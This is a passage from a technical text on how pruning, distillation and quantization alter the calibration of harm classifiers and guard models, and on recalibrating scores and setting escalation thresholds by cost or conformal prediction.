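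The two studies also differ in method. Arora and colleagues retrained the network after each round of pruning, while Lei and colleagues changed the connections during a single training run. Arora and colleagues suggest that retraining and label noise explain why their results differ from those in another report of overconfident pruned networks, which also used ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100.

Sparsity may also explain part of the conflict. Arora and colleagues chose the pruned network with the lowest test error, which often had very few weights. Their best pruned ResNet-18 kept about 50,000 of its 10.5 million weights. That is about 99.5% sparsity, well above the 95% at which the calibration error of Lei and colleagues' ResNet-50 peaked. A network with so few weights may be unable to fit every training example, which limits how confident it can become.

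Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The evidence is clearest for label noise, because changing the test labels changed the result for the same pruned networks. But label noise cannot explain why the two networks in the table above moved in opposite directions, since both were trained on the same data.

### Removing attention layers

Removing a whole layer makes a model faster on ordinary processors, but removing scattered weights often does not, because these processors handle the irregular gaps poorly. In a language model, each attention layer combines information from different words and adds the result to the values passing through the network. If a developer removes the layer, those values continue to the next part of the network unchanged.

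Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 32 or 36 layers each. They ran a small sample of web text through each model and compared every attention layer's input with its output. They then removed layers starting with those that changed their input least. They did not retrain the models, so their method differs from both ways of removing weights described above.

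Accuracy usually fell only slightly. Removing eight attention layers from Mistral 7B lowered its score on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 80.9% to 79.8%. Removing 12 lowered it to 76.1%, and removing 16 lowered it to 59.2%.

The expected calibration error (ECE) of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B generally rose as layers were removed, but on some tasks it fluctuated much more than accuracy did. One example was Llama-3 8B on TweetEval, where the model classifies tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Even its accuracy was unstable on this task, rising from 52.0% to 62.4% with eight layers removed and then dropping to 39.8% with 12.

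Tropeano and colleagues compared relative changes, which explains part of the contrast between calibration and accuracy. If ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.10 while accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, both change by five percentage points, but ECE doubles while accuracy falls by about 6%. The finding that the two often move independently does not depend on the use of relative changes.

The Qwen models were an exception, since their calibration error fell on the three sentiment tasks. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning lowered both confidence and accuracy, which narrowed the gap between them. A worse classifier can therefore have a lower ECE, as did the smaller network that Lei and colleagues trained.

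Results also fluctuated more on tasks with short answers. A longer answer averages errors over several tokens, the pieces of text a model generates one at a time, while a one-word answer depends on very few. A language model that labels messages "safe" or "unsafe" gives one-word answers, so a developer who prunes its attention layers should check the scores after each removal.

### The distillation loss

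In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the correct labels. A label says only that a message is harmful. A teacher's score of 0.6 adds that the message is a borderline case. The usual training loss combines the two:

*L* = (1 − *λ*) × H(*y*, *q*) + *λ* × *τ*² × KL(*p*<sub>τ</sub> ‖ *q*<sub>τ</sub>)

The first term, the cross-entropy H, penalizes the student when its probabilities *q* differ from the label *y*. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, *p*. The weight *λ* balances the two terms.

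The subscript *τ* is the softening temperature. Before computing the second term, the developer divides both models' logits by *τ*, which moves each model's class probabilities closer together and makes small differences between unlikely classes easier to learn. Softening also weakens the training signal, which the factor *τ*² offsets.

Softening both models does not make the student less confident. If the teacher gives a message a logit of 3, the score is 0.95. With *τ* = 4, the softened logit is 0.75 and the softened score is 0.68. The student's logit is also divided by 4, so the student matches the teacher's softened score when its own logit is 3. When it runs without softening, its score is then also 0.95.

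The developer must remove the softening before release. If the app kept dividing logits by 4, a harmless-looking message with a logit of −3 would score 0.32 instead of 0.05 and go to the server.

### How a student inherits overconfidence

The labels correct only part of a teacher's error. Suppose the teacher gives a group of messages a score of 0.05, but 20% of them are harmful. If the student cannot tell these messages apart, *λ* is 0.9 and there is no softening, the loss is lowest when the student's score is

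0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065

The student inherits 90% of the teacher's error. With *λ* = 0.5, its score would be 0.125, still below the threshold of 0.2.

In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a simple remedy in which they divided the teacher's logits by an extra 1.5 before distillation. The extra division applies only to the teacher, so the student learns the smaller logits. In the example above, the teacher's logit of 3 becomes 2, and the student learns to give the message a score of 0.88 instead of 0.95.

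The results for two pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-100 were:

| Teacher and student | Teacher's logits | Teacher ECE | Student ECE | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | Unchanged | 9.3% | 16.9% | 72.7% |
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | Divided by 1.5 | 2.9% | 8.7% | 73.7% |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | Unchanged | 11.2% | 11.1% | 75.3% |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | Divided by 1.5 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |

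WRN-16-2 had almost the same calibration error as its teacher, but ShuffleNetV1's was nearly twice as large. This may be because students usually learn from the teacher's training examples, on which the teacher is more confident than on new ones. A developer cannot assume that a student is calibrated because its teacher is, since ShuffleNetV1 still had an ECE of 8.7% after learning from a teacher with an ECE of 2.9%.

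Kim and colleagues were mainly interested in accuracy. They distilled 17 teachers into each of two students and found that the teacher's calibration error predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's own accuracy did. Calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variation in the accuracy of the two students, compared with 68% and 56% for teacher accuracy. (They used a version of calibration error that covers every class and puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin.)

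Their explanation is that an overconfident teacher adds little information beyond the labels. If the teacher's probabilities are an equal mixture of calibrated probabilities and the correct label, then with a teacher weight of *λ* = 0.9, the label's effective weight rises from 0.10 to 0.55, and the student loses half of what it could have learned from the teacher's uncertainty.

A correlation across 17 teachers could have other causes, but softening the same teacher isolates the effect of its confidence. On the ImageNet image dataset, a small MobileNet reached 68.9% accuracy without a teacher, 68.6% with an ordinary teacher and 71.6% with a softened one.

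A teacher can produce a better calibrated student even when its own calibration gets worse. Softening made the ResNet32x4 teacher slightly underconfident and raised its calibration error, measured across all classes, from 0.081 to 0.131, but the student's error on the same measure fell from 0.130 to 0.101. Kim and colleagues suggest that a slightly underconfident teacher balances the labels, which always express complete certainty.

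### When the teacher is too uncertain

In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented Calibrated Uncertainty Distillation, which trains the teacher to be less certain about difficult examples and then corrects its mistakes before distillation. When the teacher prefers a wrong class, the method moves some of that class's probability to the correct one. The amount moved is the smaller of half the wrong class's probability and 70% of the gap between the two classes' probabilities.

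They distilled BERT, a language model, into smaller versions of itself and tested them on five datasets of questions, news articles and requests to digital assistants. For the smallest student, average accuracy rose to 92.5%, from 88.2% with ordinary distillation. The calibration results depended heavily on which predictions they counted:

| Dataset | Classes | ECE on wrong predictions, three other methods | Same, new method | ECE on all predictions, three other methods | Same, new method |
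|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | 0.747–0.858 | 0.277 | 0.039–0.076 | 0.359 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.730–0.861 | 0.236 | 0.021–0.066 | 0.394 |
| MASSIVE | 60 | 0.692–0.833 | 0.586 | 0.059–0.080 | 0.101 |
| TREC | 6 | 0.870–0.950 | 0.566 | 0.013–0.023 | 0.182 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.794–0.972 | 0.801 | 0.009–0.047 | 0.061 |

ECE computed only on wrong predictions is a poor measure of calibration. Accuracy among wrong predictions is zero by definition, so this ECE is the model's average confidence when it is wrong, and any method that lowers confidence everywhere will lower it. Over all predictions, the new method had the highest ECE on every dataset because its students were underconfident.

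The correction of the teacher's mistakes can itself cause underconfidence. Suppose a calibrated teacher gives a group of messages a harm score of 0.2, and 20% are indeed harmful. For those messages the teacher prefers the wrong class, so the method moves 0.4 of the probability and raises their target to 0.6. The harmless messages keep a target of 0.2. A student that cannot tell the two apart learns the average:

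0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

The student's score is now too high, although the teacher's was right. By the same calculation, a correct score of 0.8 becomes 0.72.

The students' confidence scores did become better at separating correct from incorrect answers. On Banking77, the AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for ordinary distillation. A developer could benefit from the better ranking by resetting the threshold, but the scores would be misleading if read as probabilities.

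The method is also less useful for a harm classifier, which has only two classes. The teacher's probabilities for two classes amount to a single number, so they can't show which classes resemble each other, as they do when there are many. On two-class tasks, Kim and colleagues found that the method improved accuracy over ordinary distillation by only 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, and some other methods did better.

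### Correcting the student after training

Huang instead leaves the student's weights alone and adjusts its probabilities afterwards. The developer runs a large model and the student on the same unlabelled examples, measures how far apart their probabilities are, and chooses a distance that covers, for example, 90% of the examples. On the device, the student's output becomes the centre of a range containing every set of probabilities within that distance. If new examples resemble the old ones, the range contains the large model's answer at least 90% of the time.

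To get a single score, the method finds the lowest and highest probability of each class within the range. It then moves the same fraction of the way from lowest to highest for every class, choosing the fraction that makes the results add up to 1. With two classes, that fraction is always one half. If the small model's score is 0.05 and the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1, the possible scores run from 0 to about 0.17, and the new score is about 0.09.

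The distance is the same for every message, so messages with equal original scores get equal new scores, and a higher original score never produces a lower new one. For a two-class harm classifier, the method can therefore make scores less extreme but cannot improve their ranking.

Huang tested the method on three classes from CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With suitable settings, ECE fell by about 4% on the images and 5% on the sentences compared with the uncorrected small model. Accuracy on the images did not fall. Choosing a distance that covered too many examples eventually made both calibration and accuracy worse.

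The guarantee covers the large model's probabilities, which may themselves be wrong. If the large model gives a harmful message a score of 0.05, a range that contains 0.05 is correct by Huang's definition but doesn't help catch the message. For SNLI, Huang first applied temperature scaling to the large model, which reduces this risk.

### Combining the steps

A developer may distil a large classifier into a small one, prune the student and then quantize what remains. The effects on calibration do not simply add up. Suppose a message has a 27% chance of being harmful, which corresponds to a logit of −1. Distillation that multiplies every logit by 1.3 would give it a score of 0.21, and pruning that lowers every logit by 0.2 would give it 0.23. The app would escalate the message after either change alone, but together they lower the logit to −1.5 and the score to 0.18, so the app misses it.

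The errors can also cancel. If pruning instead divided the overconfident student's logits by 1.3, the score would return to 0.27. Quantization then adds an offset and noise, which could raise or lower the message's score.

None of the pruning and distillation studies above measured calibration after all three steps. Huang came closest, by quantizing the small SNLI model to several levels of precision. The range of probabilities still contained the large model's answer about 90% of the time, but it widened as the small model became less accurate. Huang did not compare ECE across these versions, so the experiment does not show how quantization affected the calibration of the final scores.

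The same question applies to compressed safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. Measuring accuracy won't answer it, for the same reason as with quantization alone. Developers need to run the same labelled messages through the model after every compression step, not just before and after quantization. Comparing the harm rate among messages that score near 0.2 would show which step changed the meaning of the threshold, and whether a later step reversed or worsened the change.

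## Recalibrating scores and placing thresholds by cost

Developers who know how compression has changed a model's scores can often correct them without retraining. They fit a simple function to labelled examples and apply it to every logit, so the scores match observed harm rates again. They can then calculate the escalation threshold from the cost of a check and the loss it prevents.

### Fitting a temperature

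Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature *T*, before converting it to a score:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

A temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. A temperature below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. The softening temperature in distillation uses the same arithmetic, but developers remove it before release and keep the recalibration temperature.

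To find *T*, the developer runs the finished model once on the calibration set and records each message's logit and label. For each candidate temperature, the developer computes the log loss, where *y* is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one:

log loss = −average of [*y* × ln(*s*) + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *s*)]

The best temperature gives the lowest loss. Suppose the calibration set contains 100 messages with a logit of 3, of which 88 are harmful, and 100 with a logit of −3, of which 12 are harmful.

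| Temperature | Score at logit 3 | Score at logit −3 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.409 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.381 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.433 |

A temperature of 1.5 gives the lowest loss, and the scores then match the harm rates of 88% and 12%. They match because the log loss for a group of messages with equal scores is lowest when the score equals the share of the group that is harmful.

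One temperature rarely fits all the logits in a real calibration set. At the best temperature, the sum of *z* × (*s* − *y*) over all messages is zero, so an error at a logit of −6 counts four times as much as an equal error at −1.5. The fit may therefore be better for messages far from the threshold than for those near it. After fitting, developers should still compare scores with harm rates around the threshold.

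The method also works for a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The model's harm logit is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe", so dividing both logits by *T* divides the harm logit by *T*.

### Refitting after compression

A temperature corrects the errors of one model. Suppose the full-precision classifier needs a temperature of 1.5 and pruning multiplies its logits by another 1.5, so the pruned model needs a temperature of 2.25. With the old temperature, a message with a 2% chance of being harmful would score 0.003 instead of 0.02. If pruning instead divided the logits by 1.5, the pruned model would need no correction, and the old temperature would make it underconfident.

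Developers can't predict the new temperature from the bit width. At 8 bits, Singh and Sajjad found that Llama-2-7B was consistently better calibrated, while Phi-2's calibration error changed erratically between datasets. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), a study of models that match images with text, reports that models trained on curated data were underconfident and those trained on noisy web data were overconfident. Retuning the scale of the logits after quantization helped most where calibration was worst.

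Refitting does not always require labels. Khan and Tiwari removed layers from their text classifier, then chose the temperature that brought its probabilities closest to the full-precision model's on the same unlabelled items. With up to ten layers removed, the expected calibration error (ECE) was within 1.3 percentage points of the ECE from fitting to labels. Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026), in *TempQuant*, found that matching the full-precision model in text generation gave nearly the same temperatures as tuning on labelled answers.

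A developer can therefore refit on ordinary unlabelled messages each time the compression changes. But like distillation, the method copies the original model's errors along with its probabilities, so someone still has to check the full-precision model against labelled data.

### Adding an offset or fitting a curve

Temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, because a logit of 0 divided by any number is still 0. It therefore cannot correct an offset, such as the one that quantization can introduce. Platt scaling adds a second fitted number, *b*:

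*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* × *z* + *b*)))

The developer chooses *a* and *b* together to minimize the log loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case where *b* is 0 and *a* is 1/*T*.

The two versions of the message classifier show why the offset matters. Version B's logits were all 1 lower than version A's, so if A is calibrated, Platt scaling with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 corrects every one of B's scores. No single temperature can correct them all. Message 3 has a logit of −2 under B and should have −1, which requires a temperature of 2, while message 6 has a logit of 1 and should have 2, which requires 0.5. Message 5 has a logit of 0 and should have 1, which no temperature can produce.

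Isotonic regression replaces the formula with one requirement, that the corrected score never falls as the original score rises. The developer sorts the calibration messages by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scoring group has a lower harm rate. Suppose five groups of 100 messages, in order of score, contain 1, 6, 4, 30 and 85 harmful messages. The second and third groups are out of order, so they become one group with a harm rate of 5%. New messages whose original scores fall in either group's range then get a corrected score of 0.05.

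This flexibility lets isotonic regression correct errors that are nonlinear in the logits, but it needs much more data, especially for low thresholds. If the true harm rate in a range is 2%, a sample of 100 messages contains no harmful ones about 13% of the time. Isotonic regression could then assign that whole range a score of 0. It also gives all messages in a merged group the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

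Platt scaling is a more sensible default than temperature scaling for a compressed two-class classifier with a modest calibration set. It can correct the offset that temperature scaling can't, and fitting its one extra parameter takes little extra data.

### Networks that scaling could not repair

Temperature scaling depends on the compressed model still separating the classes reasonably well. Kuang and Wong (2023), in *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks*, tested it on three image classifiers suited to mobile devices: ShuffleNetV2, GhostNet-VGG and MobileOne. They used CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST, a nine-class set of colorectal tissue images. They quantized each network in three ways: 8-bit weights and activations, 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, and 4 bits for both.

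Calibration and accuracy worsened together as precision fell. Scaling with a single temperature corrected the calibration of most of the quantized networks on CIFAR-100, but not of the MobileOne versions with 4-bit weights. MobileOne had been the best calibrated of the three models at full precision, so this failure could not have been predicted from its original calibration.

Kuang and Wong also report large remaining gaps between confidence and accuracy in every network with 4-bit activations, so the successes came mainly from networks that kept their activations at 8 bits. They attribute this to the limited effect of scaling on a network that performs badly to begin with. MobileOne and ShuffleNetV2 both rely on layers that filter each channel separately and accumulate larger quantization errors.

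Khan and Tiwari found a similar limit. After they removed twelve layers, ECE was still 28.4% with the fitted temperature, because the model's decisions had already changed. Yang and colleagues fitted the best possible temperature for each combination of quantized model and dataset. ECE and log loss improved, but accuracy and the number of decisions that differed from the full-precision model's stayed the same.

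The results of Athmaram and colleagues suggest why a single temperature can be inadequate even when a model still works. The model tended to need a higher temperature where quantization had changed the ranking of possible next tokens than where the ranking had survived, so a single temperature is a compromise between the two.

More flexible scaling does not restore lost information either. If compression left the message classifier unable to distinguish harmful from harmless messages, Platt scaling would set *a* to about 0 and give every message the same score, the average harm rate. These scores would be calibrated but useless for deciding which messages to escalate.

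### Results for guard models

Guard models are classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. The guards had 7 to 13 billion parameters, far more than most on-device classifiers. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and six of the nine guards tended to be overconfident.

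The original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix benchmark but flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

Liu and colleagues then tried temperature scaling. Since guard developers often lack labelled data from the setting where the guard will run, they first fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other benchmarks. For three guards, they also fitted temperatures on 100 examples from WildGuardMix itself. The ECE on WildGuardMix was:

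| Guard | Content | No scaling | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard | Responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Responses | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

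The temperature chosen on XSTest did little to improve calibration and sometimes made it worse. For Llama Guard, it lowered the average ECE across all seven prompt benchmarks from 28.5% to 26.3%, but most of that improvement came from XSTest itself. Across the other six, the average fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%.

Even with suitable examples, the errors on prompts stayed between 16% and 20%, and an offset is a plausible reason. A guard that misses most harmful prompts and rarely flags harmless ones has harm logits that are too low overall, and temperature scaling cannot raise them all. Liu and colleagues did not test Platt scaling, which could raise them by adding a constant.

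They tested contextual calibration, which estimates an offset without labels. It gives the guard a blank input, treats the answer as bias, and corrects every other answer by the same amount. This slightly lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards but failed badly for WildGuard, which gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. A blank prompt is harmless, so that high probability is not evidence of bias. Correcting for it adds about 5.3 to every harm logit, which would turn a score of 0.02 into 0.80. WildGuard's ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. It fell almost to zero on two benchmarks that contained only harmful prompts, where a guard that labels everything harmful is always right.

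Later results for temperature scaling look better. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. All six were overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the fitting data closely resembled the test data. Scaling can work poorly when the two differ, as in Liu and colleagues' results with XSTest.

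The temperature of 9.0 belonged to Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged about 92% of harmful items but also 85% of harmless ones. Half of the items were harmful, so only about 52% of those it flagged deserved it. A temperature of 9 turns a raw score of 0.999 into 0.68. The model probably needed a lower offset, but the only way a temperature could reduce its exaggerated scores was to pull them all towards 0.5. (Liu and colleagues searched only up to 5, which would have been too low for this model.)

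The offset can also depend on the wording of the question. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", some models switched from tending to miss harm to raising too many false alarms, or the reverse. This happened in four combinations of model and benchmark, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. A developer who changes a moderator's prompt should therefore refit its scores, even if the weights stay the same.

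Some developers now train guards to be better calibrated. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that training guards to respond more consistently to meaning improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling did. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its LLaDA-Guard, the lowest among the guards it compared. It also counts how often a guard is wrong with a confidence above 90%, which is more useful than ECE for escalation because it isolates errors that might never reach a second stage. Qwen3Guard did worse on both measures, even though it was one of the strongest classifiers.

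Unfamiliar input formats remain a problem for calibration. Every public guard that Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested in *UniGuard* had an ECE above 30% on at least one format unlike its training data, such as a log of a software agent's actions. They trained a guard with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to be relevant to on-device use, on the same cases in several formats. The training penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence because a reviewer can still correct an uncertain decision. On unfamiliar formats, the trained guard's ECE was on average 35 percentage points lower than the starting guard's.

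### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a message has a probability *p* of being harmful. Escalating it costs *c*, whether or not it turns out to be harmful. If it is harmful, escalation prevents a loss of *L*. Without escalation, the expected avoidable loss is *p* × *L*, so the app should escalate when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*

The cost *c* includes server time, any reviewer's time, and the loss of privacy when a message leaves the phone. *L* includes only the loss that the second stage would prevent. If a successful scam causes a loss of 60 units and the server catches five out of six, *L* is 50.

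If escalation has a cost of 1 and prevents a loss of 50, the threshold is 0.02. The message app's threshold of 0.2 would be right only if escalation prevented a loss five times its cost.

The rule applies to calibrated probabilities. If the model needs a temperature of 1.5, the developer has to convert the threshold before applying it to raw scores. A calibrated probability of 0.02 corresponds to a logit of −3.89. Multiplying by 1.5 gives a raw logit of −5.84, or a raw score of about 0.003.

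A raw threshold of 0.02 would be far too high, because messages at that raw score have about a 7% chance of being harmful. The app would fail to escalate messages with a 2% to 7% chance of being harmful. For example, messages with a raw score of 0.008 have a 4% chance. Escalating 1,000 of them would mean a loss of 1,000 units, while leaving them on the phone would let through about 40 harmful messages, a loss of 2,000 units.

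The lower the threshold, the more the temperature matters:

| Calibrated threshold | Raw threshold if *T* = 1.2 | Raw threshold if *T* = 1.5 | Raw threshold if *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

If the correct temperature is 1.5 but the developer estimates 1.2, the app will escalate only messages with at least a 4.3% chance of being harmful, about twice the intended 2%. Estimating the harm rate among messages near the 2% threshold also takes a lot of labelling, since 1,000 of them contain only about 20 harmful ones.

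Low thresholds also create a numerical problem. If the device stores scores as 8-bit integers from 0 to 255, each step is about 0.004, and all scores from 0.002 to 0.006 round to the same value. The app could not tell which of those scores were above a threshold of 0.003. It should compare the logit with −5.84 instead, if the logit is stored precisely enough.

The same reasoning sets the boundary between a server check and a human reviewer. Suppose a missed harmful message costs 50, a server check costs 1 and catches 90% of harmful messages, and a human review costs 5 and catches 99%. The server check is worthwhile when the probability of harm, *p*, is above 1 / (0.9 × 50), or 0.022. Human review costs 4 more and reduces the expected loss by a further 0.09 × 50 × *p*, or 4.5*p*, so it is the better choice when *p* is above 4 / 4.5, or 0.89.

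Hu uses costs to choose between moderators instead of setting thresholds. The formula adds the false-alarm rate, weighted by the share of harmless items, to the miss rate, weighted by the share of harmful items and the relative cost of a miss. OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items but rarely raised false alarms, had the lowest cost when no more than 5% of items were harmful. Hu compares the models using their default decisions. A developer who can move the thresholds should find the lowest-cost threshold for each model before comparing them, because this could change the ranking.

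### The same trade-off after recalibration

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive *a*, apply a strictly increasing function *g* to the scores. For any threshold *t*, a score *s* is at least *t* exactly when *g*(*s*) is at least *g*(*t*). If *g* maps 0.003 to 0.02, a threshold of 0.003 on the raw scores selects the same messages as a threshold of 0.02 on the calibrated scores.

Recalibration changes the numerical value of each possible threshold, but it cannot reduce misses without adding escalations, or reduce escalations without adding misses. Both versions of the message classifier have to escalate four of the six messages to catch all three harmful ones, because one harmless message ranks above the lowest-ranked harmful one, and no increasing function can change that order. Isotonic regression can't improve the ranking either, and when it merges groups of scores into a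 single value, it removes the thresholds between them.

Better calibration can still save money if it leads the developer to a better threshold. But a developer who wants a guaranteed miss rate and does not need probabilities can use conformal prediction instead.

Recalibration can improve the trade-off if the developer fits separate functions for different kinds of messages. Suppose a score of 0.05 means a 1% chance of harm for text messages but a 10% chance for emails. A single threshold on the raw scores would escalate both or neither. With separate functions, the app can escalate emails with that score without escalating the text messages.

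A classifier with several categories of harm is another exception, because even a single temperature can change how messages rank by their total probability of harm. For example, suppose two messages each have a logit of 0 for "harmless". The first has logits of −2 and −18 for two kinds of harm, and the second has −3.2 for both. Their total probabilities of harm are 0.12 and 0.08. With a temperature of 2, they become 0.27 and 0.29, so the second message now ranks higher. Developers who add up the probabilities of several categories should recalibrate the total, or check the ranking again after scaling.

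### Uncertainty bands

Some systems escalate only the items that a small model scores close to its decision threshold. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built such a system to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a language model ignore its safety rules. A list of text patterns catches obvious cases, and a decision-tree classifier running on an ordinary processor handles most of the others. The classifier escalates prompts that score within 0.15 of its decision threshold to a neural network on a graphics processor.

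On familiar kinds of jailbreak, a margin of 0.15 around the classifier's threshold sent only 1.9% of prompts to the neural network. The same margin failed when Majhi and colleagues applied the system to detecting toxic comments. Only 8% of the comments were toxic, and the classifier worked best with a threshold of 0.15. The margin therefore covered every score from 0 to 0.30, and the system escalated 99.5% of the comments. A margin of 0.05 would have covered only scores from 0.10 to 0.20.

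Centring the band on 0.5, as their general formula does, would make the system allow every comment that scores below 0.35, including those between 0.15 and 0.35 that the classifier labels toxic.

A fixed margin in score covers different distances in logits at different thresholds. A margin of 1 logit on either side of a threshold of 0.15 runs from 0.06 to 0.32, and a logit margin of any width stays above a score of zero. Developers can also match a logit margin to the noise they measured from quantization.

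Costs are a better basis for setting the edges of the band, which need not be symmetrical. The lower edge is still *c* / *L*. If blocking a harmless message costs *B*, the small model should block without a check only when (1 − *p*) × *B* is less than *c*. With an escalation cost of 1, a prevented loss of 50 and a blocking cost of 10, the band runs from 0.02 to 0.90, assuming the second stage is nearly always right.

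Escalating only the scores in a band near the threshold does not catch confident mistakes. Majhi and colleagues trained the decision-tree classifier on four collections of jailbreaks and tested it on five others. It labelled 2,307 of the 3,196 new attacks harmless, or 72.2%. The neural network caught 397 of these, so they must have been escalated, although Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as confident enough to bypass the band. The complete system missed the other 1,910, or 60% of all the new attacks. The neural network alone caught 97.5%, so most of the misses happened because the system did not escalate the attacks.

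Recalibration on familiar data did not prevent this kind of failure. Three other classifiers in the study used isotonic regression, and none caught more than 27% of the new attacks.

### Choosing a threshold on validation data

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar two-stage system for legal and compliance questions in Chinese. The output of a fast decision-tree model is final if its confidence is at least 0.70. Otherwise, the query goes to a neural network with 322 million parameters. Chen chose the 0.70 threshold using 533 validation items, separate from the training and test data, instead of relying on a default margin.

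The fast model had an ECE of 13.11%, and Chen describes no recalibration, so a confidence of 0.70 doesn't mean the model is right 70% of the time. This is acceptable here because Chen chose the threshold by its results on labelled data, but a developer could not reuse that threshold for another model or derive it from costs.

Chen's selection rule also reflects different priorities from a harm detector's. It minimizes errors within a limit on response time and penalizes false alarms more than misses. The resulting confidence rule never escalates a query with a harm score below 0.30. With calibrated scores, that lower limit would make sense only if the loss prevented by escalation were just over three times the cost of escalating.

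An offline test on 635 items shows how much the threshold matters:

| Confidence needed to avoid escalation | Share escalated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 97.17% |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 97.32% |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 98.58% |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 98.58% |

At a threshold of 0.70, escalating about 53 items produced only one more correct decision than never escalating. A threshold of 0.80 produced nine more but sent a third of the items to the larger model.

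The live test of the 0.70 threshold had only 130 queries, of which the system escalated seven. It decided 129 correctly, three more than the fast model alone. The contrast with the offline result shows how uncertain such small numbers are. The system also raised no false alarms on the 48 harmless queries, but a system with a true false-alarm rate of 6% would also raise none about one time in twenty.

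Chen ran the live test on an Intel Xeon server processor and a Huawei Ascend 910C, a data-centre accelerator. The average response time of 42 milliseconds therefore cannot be used to estimate response times on a phone, where the first stage would run on a much weaker processor and each escalation would cross a mobile network.

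## Setting thresholds with conformal guarantees

A developer who wants to miss no more than 1% of harmful messages can set the threshold with split conformal prediction. This method uses the order of the scores, so it works even if the scores are poorly calibrated. It requires a calibration set that was not used to build the classifier.

### From ranked scores to a threshold

The developer runs *n* harmful messages through the finished model, ranks their scores, and chooses *α*, the highest acceptable miss rate. The threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

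*k* = the whole part of *α* × (*n* + 1)

Take nine harmful messages that score 0.04, 0.11, 0.19, 0.35, 0.52, 0.66, 0.78, 0.90 and 0.97. If *α* is 0.2, *k* is 2 and the threshold is 0.11.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which here means that the nine messages and the next harmful one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The app misses the new message only if it scores below 0.11. At most one of the nine calibration scores can then be lower, so the new message must have the lowest or second-lowest score of all ten. Each of the ten positions is equally likely, so the probability of a miss is 2/10. In general,

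P(miss) = *k* / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Tied scores can only lower the probability, because the app escalates messages that score exactly at the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) uses the same rank argument to prove the general result. That result requires no assumption about how the classifier works or how its scores are distributed.

With 999 harmful messages and an *α* of 0.01, *k* is 10. The developer sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, and a new harmful message falls below it at most 1% of the time. With fewer than 99 harmful messages, *k* is 0, so no calibration score is low enough to serve as the threshold, and the app has to escalate every message to keep the 1% guarantee.

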